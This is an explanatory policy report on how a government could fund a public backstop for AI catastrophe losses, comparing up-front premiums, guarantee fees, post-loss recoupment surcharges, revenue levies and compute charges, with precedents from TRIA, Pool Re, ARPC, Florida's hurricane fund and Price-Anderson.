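# How to pay for a public backstop against AI catastrophes: premiums, recoupment, revenue levies and compute charges

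## What a public AI loss layer is and what its funding has to do

A public AI loss layer is the part of the damage from an AI catastrophe that the state promises to pay for once losses exceed what the responsible firm and the private insurance market can pay. Governments have made such promises for terrorism and nuclear accidents. No government appears to have made one for AI, though several writers have proposed versions, all of which raise the problem of who supplies the money. That problem is no longer remote in the United States, where the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that this move sets up future disputes over who pays.

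There is no AI scheme to observe, so the case for a public layer rests on proposals, the economic theory of accidents, and precedents from nuclear power and terrorism insurance.

### How cover is stacked

Insurers arrange cover for very large losses in layers, together called a tower. The firm that caused the damage pays the first layer. Its insurers pay the next, up to the limit in their policies. The whole industry can carry a layer above that, for instance through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers, and the state pays last. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual for frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The retention is whatever a firm, an insurer or the industry must bear before the state pays.

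American nuclear power works this way, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the insurers' layer at about $500 million and the industry's at about $13 billion, with the government above both. On those figures, insurers would pay $0.5 billion of a $20 billion accident and the nuclear industry would pay $13 billion, leaving $6.5 billion to the government.

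### Why the top band might fall to the state

Private insurance works by pooling losses that do not happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million to an AI failure. It should expect average claims of $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, an insurer with $200 million available to pay claims has less than a 0.2% chance of running out of money in any year. Now suppose that all 1,000 businesses run the same model, and that a defect in the model hits all of them or none. Average claims are still $100 million a year, but about once a century the insurer faces $10 billion in claims, fifty times what it has.

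Real AI exposure lies between those two cases. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, which moves exposure towards the bad case. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found no product that publicly offers to cover the many claims that could follow from one model's failure. They think the obstacle is structural. A faulty model update lacks the outside trigger and measurable strength of a hurricane, and a premium large enough for the worst case would exceed what buyers would pay. A state can borrow against future taxes, so it does not need to hold enough money for the worst case in advance.

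Lawyers and economists call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages it owed. If a firm with $5 billion causes $50 billion of harm, it loses $5 billion, and its owners are no worse off than if the accident had been a tenth the size. Victims are not fully compensated, and the firm has too little reason to be careful.

How well the judgment-proof argument applies to AI developers depends on the size of the loss. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which developers could meet a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most cover that any company seems able to buy commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could. Several start-ups plausibly could not, although that assessment was based on 2025 finances and is out of date for the largest of them. Contrary to the general direction of Trout's earlier work, the paper concluded that insolvency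 was not the main thing distorting how much care developers take, and put more weight on other pressures such as the race for market share. The judgment-proof argument is therefore weaker at $20 billion than its popularity suggests. It is stronger for the losses a public layer is meant to cover, which run to several hundred billion dollars and could exceed the net assets of even the richest developer.

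Insurers have been pulling back from covering AI losses. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, written by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (September 2026), reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites press reports that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force and no replacement product from state-licensed insurers. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions would themselves create confusion, according to Saini (2026) in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. But exclusion is not yet the norm, as RAND researchers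 who read insurers' filings found that most carriers had declared no position on AI losses, according to Hinton (2026) in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*.

The exclusions mostly affect ordinary businesses that use AI, and a public layer that covers only extreme losses would not directly help a builder whose policy excludes a chatbot's mistake. It could help indirectly, because an insurer who knows that someone else will take the extreme losses may be willing to cover the moderate ones. Trout and colleagues credit Price-Anderson with that effect. They also point to the months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover, airlines could not fly without it, and major building projects stopped until the federal government stepped in.

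Frontier developers can buy far less than $20 billion of cover today. CSIS cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million. Trout and colleagues nonetheless expect that catastrophes in the low tens of billions would strain private markets without exceeding their capacity. The gap between what AI developers can buy now and what insurers and investors could carry in principle makes it hard to decide where a public layer should start. A layer starting near $300 million would take over business that the private market might eventually carry, while one starting in the tens of billions would leave a gap in cover below it until that market grows.

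The state arguably carries the top band of losses already. After a large enough disaster, a government will help victims and rescue important industries, and nobody would believe a promise to refuse. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) makes this argument for an explicit scheme. Developers now have an unwritten guarantee and pay nothing for it. This encourages moral hazard, in which people take more risk because they don't bear its full cost. A written guarantee at least lets the state attach conditions and charge developers for the cover.

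Critics doubt that the charge for a backstop would ever match its benefit. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) sets out the objection that state-backed schemes socialise losses while profits stay private, and that they may set off a race to the bottom in regulation. Leung and colleagues compared six ways of handling the failure of a widely used model. They rated a government backstop the worst for moral hazard and expected it to arrive last, since no AI disaster has yet forced governments to create one. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insurability are exaggerated and expect a private market to grow, as one did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a free backstop can make firms less careful even if no one ever claims on it, which is one of the better reasons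 to charge for it.

### Two proposals and a doubtful set of numbers

Allen's paper for CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal layer now and phase it in, because no one yet has loss data to guide the design. Federal money would cover losses above the industry layer and would not replace industry money. The statute would define in advance which model failures count, how large the combined losses must be, and which official certifies the event. The recommendation prefers Price-Anderson as a template and treats the structure of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), the American scheme for terrorism losses, as a subsidy, but other passages call for a TRIA-style backstop. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI systems, sponsored the work.

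*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, is mainly about ordinary insurance for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells such insurance, led it, and the authors include staff of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, who do not all endorse every claim. Its treatment of catastrophes is, in its own description, preliminary. It sketches four parts that could work together:

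- a mutual for frontier developers;
- catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs;
- special liability rules, one of which would spread a bankrupt developer's unpaid damages over its competitors;
- a government backstop, in return for which the state could demand security measures, transparency and premium contributions.

CSIS attributes to the AIUC-led report an AI tower with a private retention of roughly $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Neither number is an estimate of what AI needs, because the report's text uses them for other things. The $500 million is the insurers' layer for nuclear power, where the industry layer is about $13 billion, and "low tens of billions" is the size of catastrophe that private markets could just about absorb. CSIS may have drawn on the report's diagram of a hypothetical AI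 tower, but the proportions there are labeled illustrative.

The two documents are also less independent than they look. CSIS relies on the AIUC-led report for its layered design, and that report's lead author, Cristian Trout, wrote much of the earlier work too, including *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from the nuclear scheme. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones would be.

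### When to collect, and on what

Funding a public backstop involves two separate choices: when the state collects, and which quantity (the assessment base) it uses to calculate each payer's share. The state can collect premiums before a catastrophe or recoup its costs afterward. With either timing, it can use revenue or compute as the base.

An up-front charge is any payment the state collects before a loss, whether or not the price reflects risk. Under recoupment, the state pays first and then recovers its money through a surcharge on a defined group. A revenue levy takes a percentage of a firm's AI revenue. A compute charge is a price per unit of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The charge can instead apply to effective compute, which is that number multiplied by a factor for gains in algorithmic efficiency.

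| Assessment base | Before a loss | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance premiums | The state reinsures companies that cover AI risks and takes a share of their premiums | A surcharge on insurance policies until the state has its money back, as under TRIA |
| AI revenue | A yearly percentage levy that goes into a fund | The same levy, starting only after a payout |
| Training compute | A fee for each large training run, as Trout proposes | A surcharge per unit of compute on models that firms train after a payout |

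TRIA is law and Trout's fee is a published proposal. The other entries are illustrations.

The timing of a charge determines how much money is available when a catastrophe happens and whether current or future firms provide it. The charge's base, such as revenue or compute, determines how the bill is divided among the firms that exist when it is collected and how each can reduce its share. A revenue levy that starts after a payout therefore has the same timing problems as recoupment.

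Two other details can matter as much as either choice. The first is what an up-front charge pays for. A premium-like charge is meant to cover the state's expected losses, while a guarantee fee pays only for the state's promise and leaves the losses to some other source. The second is whether the rate varies with the danger a firm poses. The American government set indemnity fees for nuclear plants by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount. Trout points out that this gave operators no reason to take more care, except in choosing a plant's size at the design stage.

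### Four tests for a funding method

A firm that owes a charge may not bear all of it, because it can raise prices or hold down wages instead of accepting lower profits. Economists use the term "incidence" for who bears the charge after prices, wages and profits have adjusted. Pass-through is the share that customers bear through higher prices. If a firm owes $100 million and its customers bear $70 million of that, pass-through is 70%.

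Economists also separate two ways of reducing risk. Care means doing a risky thing more safely, such as testing a model for longer before release. Activity means how much of the risky thing a firm does, such as how many large models it trains. In the simplest version,

expected harm = *n* × *p* × *L*,

where *n* is the number of risky acts, *p* the chance that each goes wrong and *L* the damage if it does. Care lowers *p* or *L*, and a cut in activity lowers *n*. In theory a firm takes the right amount of care when its last dollar of precaution prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

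With those terms in hand, there are four things to ask of any method.

The money must be available when a catastrophe happens, because victims cannot wait twenty years for a surcharge to raise it. Either a fund must already hold the money, or the state must be able and willing to borrow it.

Whether the cost falls fairly depends on its incidence, meaning who ultimately bears it, which may not be whoever is billed. People also disagree about what fairness requires. Charging firms in proportion to the risk they create, charging them in proportion to what they earn, and charging everyone who benefits from AI would divide the cost very differently.

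The charge should encourage firms to take more care by letting those that do pay less. A badly designed charge doesn't reward care and instead lets firms save money by rearranging their accounts or training runs.

The funding method has to keep working as firms enter and leave the market. The developer that caused a disaster may be bankrupt before the state starts to recover its money, and a new firm may face a surcharge for an accident that happened before it existed. Firms can also merge or move abroad, so a levy that seemed to cover many firms when the law passed can end up with only one or two payers.

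Funding goals can conflict, so a method that meets one may fail another. A small surcharge on every commercial insurance policy in the country would raise money dependably and outlast any single AI company, but it would give developers no reason to test their models longer.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the industry consists of three firms and a public layer pays up to $50 billion. Each year there is a 1% chance of a loss that uses up the whole layer and a 99% chance that the state pays nothing. The expected cost is 0.01 × $50 billion, or $0.5 billion a year.

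| Firm | AI revenue per year | Share of revenue | Training compute per year (units of 10²⁶ operations) | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | 60% | 4 | 40% |
| B | $30 billion | 30% | 4 | 40% |
| C | $10 billion | 10% | 2 | 20% |
| Total | $100 billion | 100% | 10 | 100% |

All of these numbers are made up, including the 1%. The choice of base matters a good deal. Firm A earns twice as much as firm B from the same amount of compute, so switching from revenue to compute cuts A's share of any bill from 60% to 40%, and the same switch doubles firm C's share. The table doesn't show which firm is the most dangerous, since a careful developer and a reckless one can have the same revenue and compute.

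The $50 billion is the height of the layer, which starts where the retention ends. Trout and colleagues also use $50 billion, as a rule of thumb for losses too large for private markets, but the two figures are unrelated. Real layers would also face partial losses, which the example ignores to keep the arithmetic short. The example still shows the main difficulty in funding the layer. The average cost is $0.5 billion a year, but in any given year the state owes either nothing or $50 billion, which is a hundred years of average cost at once.

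## Premiums and guarantee fees paid before any loss

In the example with three firms, the public layer costs an average of $0.5 billion a year, but $50 billion in the one bad year. Insurers prepare for such years by collecting premiums in years with few losses, and a state could do the same. The evidence in this section comes from schemes for terrorism, hurricanes, cyclones and floods, from insurance economics, and from arithmetic on the invented example.

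### Paying for losses or paying for a promise

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, distinguishes a premium-like charge from a guarantee fee, which it calls a backstop charge. GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2017) considered both for TRIA. A premium-like charge could replace recoupment, while a guarantee fee could leave recoupment in place to cover the losses.

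A guarantee fee can be much smaller than a premium-like charge. For the layer in the example, a premium-like charge has to average at least $0.5 billion a year, or the state loses money over time. A guarantee fee of $50 million could be enough, as long as the $50 billion comes from somewhere else.

GAO judged both charges against four objectives:

- Economic efficiency means that payers pay according to their risk, and pay less if they reduce it. Compulsory participation helps, because otherwise the safest firms may leave.
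- Equity means that similar payers pay similar amounts, with some regard for what they can afford.
- Revenue adequacy means that the charge covers the intended share of losses over time, with another source of money if it falls short.
- A low administrative burden means that the charge is simple to collect and check.

No design does well on all four. Charging by risk is efficient, but a small firm with a dangerous product may be unable to pay. Raising enough revenue is even harder. Some in the insurance industry told GAO that a charge big enough to cover the government's terrorism losses would be prohibitively expensive, and one insurer thought it could drive buyers away. The government would then have to find the money elsewhere.

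The administrative burden is a fairly weak objection to charging up front. Treasury officials estimated that an up-front charge would need 15 to 20 more full-time staff, while the present scheme would need three after an attack. The cost of those staff is tiny compared with a $50 billion layer. An AI fund might also have only a handful of developers to bill, instead of more than 1,000 insurers, though judging how dangerous each developer is would be harder than billing them.

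A guarantee fee avoids most of these conflicts because the state can set it without estimating losses and firms can afford it. But it leaves nearly the whole loss unfunded, and charging every firm the same fee gives none of them a reason to be careful.

### Building the price

The price of cover against a rare disaster has three parts:

premium = expected loss + load for bearing risk + expenses

In the example, the expected loss is $0.5 billion a year. Expenses are staff, modeling and claims handling. The load is what the seller charges for the possibility of a terrible year, and it can be the largest part of the premium. *A proposal for a US federal property reinsurer* (Collier, Keys and Mulder, 2026) divides the load into the cost of capital and an uncertainty load. The cost of capital arises because a private reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, needs investors to put up money they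 may lose, and they want a return every year, even when nothing happens. Sellers add the uncertainty load because they may have misjudged the risk, and one misjudged disaster can bankrupt them.

GAO reported that national terrorism schemes generally paid private reinsurers between 2% and 3% of the amount of cover each year, which gives a rough idea of how large the load can be. At 2.5%, the $50 billion layer would cost $1.25 billion a year, of which $0.5 billion would cover the expected loss and $0.75 billion would be load and expenses. Private cover for AI would probably cost more, and $50 billion of it may not be available.

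A state can charge a smaller load because it doesn't need to hold the money for claims in advance. Collier and colleagues want Congress to create a federal reinsurer, which they call US Re, for the most extreme disaster losses on American homes. It would borrow at the federal government's low interest rates after a catastrophe, and even a severe storm would not threaten the government's solvency. It could also keep its prices steady, whereas private reinsurance for American catastrophes roughly doubled in price between 2017 and 2024. In the year after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, reinsurance cost five to seven times its earlier average.

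There is some evidence that public cover lowers prices. Collier and colleagues cite Solomon (2024), who found that Australia's public cyclone reinsurer lowered premiums by 21% and raised the availability of cover by 11%. But premiums can fall because capital is cheaper or because the state undercharges for the risk, and we can't tell which from the size of the fall. Taxpayers still carry the risk even when the government can borrow cheaply, and a government that sets the load at zero lets developers use its credit for free.

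### Guessing the expected loss

For AI, the difficulty starts with the first term, expected losses. US Re would estimate expected losses for each property using several commercial catastrophe models, and an independent panel of experts would recommend revisions. Such models combine records of past disasters with data on terrain, buildings and repair costs. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the models' estimates still vary substantially.

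Terrorism is harder to price because attackers choose their targets and change tactics when defenses improve. Industry associations and insurers told GAO that no reliable method existed for estimating such losses and questioned how the government could set a risk-based price without one. AI has the same problem when the danger comes from misuse. AI also has no record of catastrophic losses, and developers replace their models long before one could build up.

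If the true chance of a full loss could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5% a year, the expected annual loss is between $0.1 billion and $2.5 billion, and the right premium could be 25 times larger at the top of the range than at the bottom. Experience narrows that range slowly. Fifty years without a catastrophe would be little help in distinguishing a 1% annual chance from a 0.2% one, because the probability of such a run is 61% in the first case and 90% in the second.

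US Re would also reduce or drop the uncertainty load, on the ground that a government can absorb the losses if its estimate is wrong. That is reasonable for hurricanes, because the models can be checked against decades of storms. It is much riskier for AI. If the state prices the layer at 0.2% when the correct rate is 1%, it gives away four-fifths of the cover's value.

Alternatively, a fund could sell a small catastrophe bond and infer a price from the return that investors demand. Collier and colleagues reject this as a benchmark for US Re, because the return would include the private capital costs that US Re exists to avoid. Their objection is weaker for AI. Where no good model exists, an inflated price set by investors with their own money at stake may be better than an official guess, and the state could subtract an allowance for capital costs.

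### A small reserve and a large loss

Even a perfectly priced premium builds a fund slowly. Premiums of $0.5 billion a year add up to $2.5 billion after five years, ignoring interest. That would cover 5% of a full loss of $50 billion, and the state would have to pay the other $47.5 billion.

Filling the fund would take a hundred years, with a 63% chance of a catastrophe before then. If the fund earned 3% a year, it would be full in about 47 years, and that chance would fall to 38%. The state could charge more, but to save $50 billion in ten years it would need $5 billion a year, ten times the expected loss and 5% of the three firms' revenue.

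Australia has had a milder version of this experience. The Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation (ARPC), a public body, opened a cyclone pool in July 2022. According to ARPC's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), the pool collected A$651 million in premiums in 2024-25. Its first major loss, from Tropical Cyclone Alfred in 2025, came to A$1.8 billion, nearly three years of premiums. The pool ended the year owing A$734 million more than it owned. ARPC expects to pay the claims from the pool's assets and future premiums, without calling on the government's guarantee.

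So a scheme that collects premiums in advance recovered part of a loss afterwards. That is manageable in Australia, where the law requires insurers to take part and the loss was less than three years' premiums, whereas a full loss in the AI example equals a hundred years' premiums.

### How existing schemes fill the gap

GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2016) examined six national terrorism schemes in depth. Those in Australia, Austria, India, Spain and the United Kingdom collect money before any loss, and only the American one collects afterwards. GAO picked the six to show different designs, so they don't indicate how common prefunding is.

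Only the British and Australian schemes pay their governments for a guarantee. Austria's and India's governments bear none of the losses, while Spain's bears all of them through a public reserve with an unlimited guarantee. Prefunding has covered the losses from attacks in these countries, but none of those losses was close to catastrophic. Spain's scheme paid €98 million for two bombings in the 2000s, and India's paid 1.5 billion rupees (about $128 million) after the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, both without government help.

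The British scheme, Pool Re, was set up in 1993, after IRA bombings led insurers to stop covering commercial buildings against terrorism. It is a mutual whose members pay premiums that have traditionally varied with location, and it pays the Treasury for an unlimited loan facility. Pool Re's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026) shows £266.7 million of premium revenue for the year to March 2026. The Treasury received half of the premiums written in the year, £131.9 million, plus a quarter of the surplus, £101.2 million.

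That £233.1 million is a guarantee fee, since Pool Re would have to repay anything it borrowed. A British official told GAO that the Treasury raised the fee in 2015 to reflect what backing the scheme might cost the government in capital. But the formula doesn't track the threat from terrorism. A good year in the markets raises the fee even if the threat hasn't changed, and last year Pool Re made £493.5 million on its investments, nearly twice its premiums.

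ARPC's terrorism pool, which opened in 2003, depends much more on its government. It has A$13.7 billion available for claims, including a A$10 billion government guarantee and A$2.15 billion of private reinsurance, according to ARPC's *Corporate Plan 2025-29* (2025). After 22 years, its own net assets are A$1.5 billion, or 11% of the total. The pool paid the government nothing at first so that it could build a reserve. The Australian Treasury then judged the reserve large enough and began to draw on it. GAO records a payment of A$150 million for the guarantee in 2014.

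The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund relies on borrowing as well as premiums. The state set it up in 1993, after Hurricane Andrew bankrupted 11 insurers, and requires every home insurer in Florida to buy reinsurance from it. Premiums depend on catastrophe models and the location of the insured homes, and include an extra amount to build up cash. Collier and colleagues report that the fund had a balance of $7 billion in 2024, plus $3.25 billion it had raised by selling bonds before any storm. State law caps its payouts at $17 billion a year, so it might have to borrow another $6.75 billion after a very bad season.

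The state doesn't guarantee those bonds. The fund repays bonds sold after a storm partly through emergency assessments on almost all property and casualty insurers in Florida. GAO notes that these include insurers that don't participate in the fund. Florida used this power after the 2004 and 2005 hurricanes, and policyholders spent years paying off the bonds.

| | Pool Re, March 2026 | ARPC terrorism pool, June 2025 | Florida fund, 2024 |
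|---|---|---|---|
| Own savings | £7.4 billion | A$1.5 billion | $7 billion |
| Private reinsurance and catastrophe bonds | £2.85 billion | A$2.15 billion | None |
| Borrowing or guarantee | Unlimited Treasury loan, which Pool Re must repay | A$10 billion government guarantee | $3.25 billion borrowed in advance, and almost $15 billion that it could borrow after a storm |

Florida's fund has savings equal to 41% of its maximum payout, a high share because the fund covers a middle layer of losses and leaves the most extreme ones to private insurers. Storms reach that layer fairly often, so the premiums are large relative to the cover. A public layer for AI would cover the most extreme losses, where losses are rarest and premiums accumulate most slowly.

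Private reinsurance could fill some of an AI fund's gap immediately. If it cost 2.5% of the cover, a year's premium of $0.5 billion would buy $20 billion of protection, eight times what the fund would save in five years. But spending the premium on reinsurance would leave the fund with nothing to save, and it might not find sellers. Pool Re and ARPC have each bought the equivalent of only a few billion dollars of cover, for a risk that reinsurers understand better than they understand AI risk. The Florida fund bought none in 2024 because prices were too high.

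For the rest, US Re's design is the clearest model. It would spend its reserves first, then draw on payments the Treasury had contracted to make, and borrow from the Treasury only in the most extreme cases. US Re would pay for the contract in advance at a price equal to the Treasury's expected loss plus the cost of supplying cash quickly, so that taxpayers broke even over time. This premium-like charge corresponds to the guarantee fee that Pool Re pays. Collier and colleagues suggest making participation compulsory for the highest layers, since otherwise insurers might hand over only their worst risks.

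The argument for collecting in advance is that the money will be there when people need it and that those who create the risk will have paid. This holds only if the government neither spends the reserve nor underprices the cover.

### Whether the money is there

The obvious objection is that the fund would cover only 5% of a full loss early in its life. The government would have to borrow the other $47.5 billion, and if it can borrow that much, it can borrow the full $50 billion. Pool Re took 33 years to build its £7.4 billion fund, and it paid only £634 million in claims over that time. A large attack in its first decade would have left it with much less money.

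The Treasury's legal commitment to lend guarantees payment after a full loss, and a government could make that commitment without collecting any money beforehand. A prefunded pool can still help, even if it doesn't cover the whole layer. A few billion dollars would pay the first claims while officials arranged the rest, and most losses that reached the layer might use only part of it. A representative of one terrorism scheme also told GAO that collecting in advance makes it easier for a scheme to buy private reinsurance.

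If an AI catastrophe pushed down share prices, a fund that held shares would shrink just when it had to pay. Government bonds would be safer, but they would earn less, so the fund would grow more slowly.

### Whether those who create the risk pay

An up-front charge collects money from firms while they can still pay. A developer that goes bankrupt after causing a catastrophe will have contributed something, whereas a later surcharge would fall entirely on others. The contribution would be small, though. If the state divided the $0.5 billion by revenue, firm A would have paid $1.5 billion in five years, or 3% of a $50 billion loss. Insurance premiums are normally small relative to the losses they cover, and this is fair if each firm's premium matches its risk.

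The difficulty with the claim is matching premiums to risk. Terrorism pools use location as a proxy for risk. GAO found that insurers paid Pool Re more for buildings in central London than for those in rural areas, and that businesses could earn a 2.5% discount for precautions such as concrete barriers. Nobody has an equivalent measure for AI. Trout's fee for each large training run would be an attempt at one, and deposit insurers have tried something similar with banks. Until such a measure works, a premium based on revenue or compute charges a careful developer as much as a reckless one of the same size.

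A state insurance regulator told GAO that a fair charge would be easier to set after an event, when the size of the losses is known. But knowing the total doesn't show who should pay it, and a surcharge after a catastrophe can still fall on firms that did nothing wrong. Advance funds also have a fairness problem when firms join late, as has happened with bank resolution funds. Under either approach, firms may pass the cost on to customers, which is why GAO also estimated the effect on prices.

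### Whether the government leaves the money alone

The National Flood Insurance Program, which sells federal flood cover to property owners, charged less than the risk justified for decades. Collier and colleagues trace the resulting debt to the Treasury, which stood at $17.7 billion after Hurricane Katrina. Congress voted in 2012 to phase out subsidies for older homes, then slowed or reversed many of the increases in 2014 after coastal politicians objected. In 2017 it canceled $16 billion of the debt, but by March 2025 the program owed $22.5 billion.

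A government can also spend the money while it is still counted as available for claims. Pool Re says it has £13.1 billion available to meet claims, but that total includes the £2.37 billion it has paid the Treasury since 2001. British officials told GAO that those payments go into general revenue and that the Treasury records them so it can credit them to Pool Re if the scheme needs a loan. The government would have to tax or borrow to replace the £2.37 billion, so only about £10.7 billion is available to pay claims before taxpayers are exposed.

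A government that spends a reserve built from premium-like charges on other things is raiding it, whereas it can spend a guarantee fee because the fee pays for a promise that still binds it. The usual safeguard is to put the reserve out of the government's reach, as Britain did by leaving Pool Re's investments with a mutual. US Re would have long-term authorization and a scientific board whose members served staggered terms. It would also sell only to insurers and reinsurers, so homeowners would never see its prices and would have less reason to complain to Congress about them. Collier and colleagues admit that no public reinsurer could be completely immune from political pressure, especially as the president's authority over federal agencies grows. They are somewhat reassured that Congress has not reversed the flood program's latest reforms, which have priced each property individually since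 2022.

Pressure on an AI fund would come from a few rich companies that lobby, rather than from millions of customers who vote, as in flood insurance. After twenty years without a claim, those companies would have a persuasive case for paying less. Making the fund a mutual owned by the companies would protect it from the Treasury but not from the companies themselves. Between 2016 and 2025, Pool Re paid its members £597 million in dividends, almost as much as it has paid in terrorism claims since 1993.

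## Surcharges that recover the money after a loss

A government can borrow the whole sum after a loss and recover it later, instead of building a reserve in advance. TRIA does this with a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. Nobody has to estimate the chance of an attack, and there is no reserve for a legislature to spend on other things. But the method only works if a later government is willing to collect the surcharge.

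Nobody knows how well TRIA's surcharge would work, because TRIA has never paid a claim. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) confirmed in June that the government had certified no attack and made no payments. Hemenway's *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026) reported the same in late September. The closest test is the Florida hurricane fund's emergency assessments, which policyholders did pay. The other evidence is the law itself, GAO's simulations, the nuclear scheme, one legal proposal for AI, and arithmetic.

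### How TRIA divides a loss

TRIA requires insurers to offer their business customers terrorism cover on much the same terms as the rest of the policy. Customers may refuse it. The law applies to most commercial property and casualty insurance, a broad class that includes fire, general liability and workers' compensation policies. After an attack, the steps are as follows:

1. The Treasury secretary consults the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security, then decides whether to certify the event as an act of terrorism. An event with insured losses of $5 million or less cannot qualify.
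2. The government pays nothing unless insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in the year. This threshold is the trigger.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the previous year on the types of insurance that TRIA covers.
4. Above the deductible, the Treasury repays 80% of the insurer's losses, and the insurer bears the other 20%.
5. Cover stops once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year. Nobody owes anything above that cap, except that each insurer must still pay up to its deductible.
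6. The Treasury recovers money through a surcharge on every policy of the types that TRIA covers.

The surcharge falls on a much wider group than those who benefited. It applies to customers of insurers that lost nothing in the attack, and to businesses that turned down terrorism cover. The Congressional Research Service says that between 60% and nearly 80% of businesses buy the cover, so more than a fifth do not.

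Suppose an attack in 2026 causes $40 billion of insured losses, all at insurers that together earned $50 billion in premiums the year before. Their deductibles total $10 billion. If each insurer loses more than its deductible, the Treasury pays 80% of the remaining $30 billion, or $24 billion. The insurers pay the other $6 billion plus their deductibles, for a total of $16 billion.

GAO warned in 2020 that disputes over these steps could arise after an attack, because some insurers counted the part of a loss that policyholders bear themselves toward the $200 million trigger and the $100 billion cap, while the Treasury did not. An AI scheme would have more to define, including whether a thousand separate claims over one faulty model count as a single event.

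### What the government must recover

The amount the Treasury has to recover depends on three quantities. *L* is the total insured loss, up to the $100 billion cap. *I* is the part that insurers bear themselves, through their deductibles and their 20% share. *R* is the industry retention, a figure that the Treasury publishes each year. The rule is:

mandatory amount = min(*L*, *R*) − *I*, or zero if that is negative

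surcharges to collect = 1.4 × mandatory amount

discretionary amount = *L* − *I* − mandatory amount

*R* is more like a target for the total that insurers and their customers should bear by the end. Its name is misleading, because the government can start paying before insurers have paid that much. If insurers' own losses fall short of the target, a surcharge makes up the difference.

The Treasury can choose whether to recover the rest of its money. According to GAO, the factors it may consider include the cost to taxpayers, the state of the economy and whether small businesses can afford insurance. A discretionary surcharge can add no more than 3% a year to premiums, and it has no deadline. The mandatory surcharge has no cap, so the Treasury must set it high enough to recover the required amount by the deadline.

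For 2026, *R* is $58.7 billion, according to the Treasury Department's *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2026 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2025). The table applies the rule to attacks of different sizes. The first three rows use the same insurers as before, with $50 billion in premiums. In the last row, the attack hits every insurer in the country, and each loses at least its deductible. Their premiums total $319.2 billion, the figure for 2024.

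| Insured loss, and who has it | Insurers bear | Government pays first | Mandatory amount | Surcharges at 140% | Discretionary amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion, some insurers | $16.0 billion | $24.0 billion | $24.0 billion | $33.6 billion | None |
| $58.7 billion, some insurers | $19.7 billion | $38.9 billion | $38.9 billion | $54.5 billion | None |
| $100 billion, some insurers | $28.0 billion | $72.0 billion | $30.7 billion | $42.9 billion | $41.3 billion |
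| $100 billion, all insurers | $71.1 billion | $28.9 billion | None | None | $28.9 billion |

### Why a very large attack may require no repayment

The last row looks like a mistake. The government must recover 140% of what it paid if an attack causes $40 billion in losses for a few insurers, but it doesn't have to recover anything if an attack causes $100 billion in losses across all insurers, even though it pays more.

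This is because insurers in the last row have already borne $71.1 billion, more than the $58.7 billion target, so the law treats the industry as having paid its share. A practical argument for this is that a surcharge would raise the price of insurance just after insurers had suffered their worst year ever. GAO's 2020 report gives the same reason why the Treasury might waive discretionary recoupment.

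The second and third rows show a milder version of the effect. Once losses pass *R*, each extra $10 billion of loss adds $8 billion to what the government pays and $2 billion to what insurers bear. Because insurers bear $2 billion more, the mandatory amount falls by $2 billion. GAO found the same pattern when it simulated attacks under the 2016 rules. Losses of $40 billion to $50 billion generally produced the largest mandatory amounts.

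Under the 2026 rules, a loss is unlikely to avoid mandatory recoupment entirely. A $100 billion loss would do so only if the affected insurers earned about three-quarters of all premiums, and a single terrorist attack would probably not spread its damage that widely. An AI failure might, because a defective model could hit the whole economy at once. If insurers covered the claims, TRIA's formula would require the least repayment for this kind of loss. Congress could copy the formula for AI and leave taxpayers paying for the catastrophes it had meant to address. A simple fix would be to make the federal government's whole payment recoverable, with a longer deadline for larger sums.

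### Why the surcharge collects 140%

The original law required the government to recoup 100% of the mandatory amount. Congress raised this to 133% in 2007 and 140% in 2015. GAO found no substantive discussion of the reason in the congressional record. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, has suggested that the amount above 100% could make up for the tax revenue lost when businesses deduct the surcharge, and could also pay the government something for bearing the risk.

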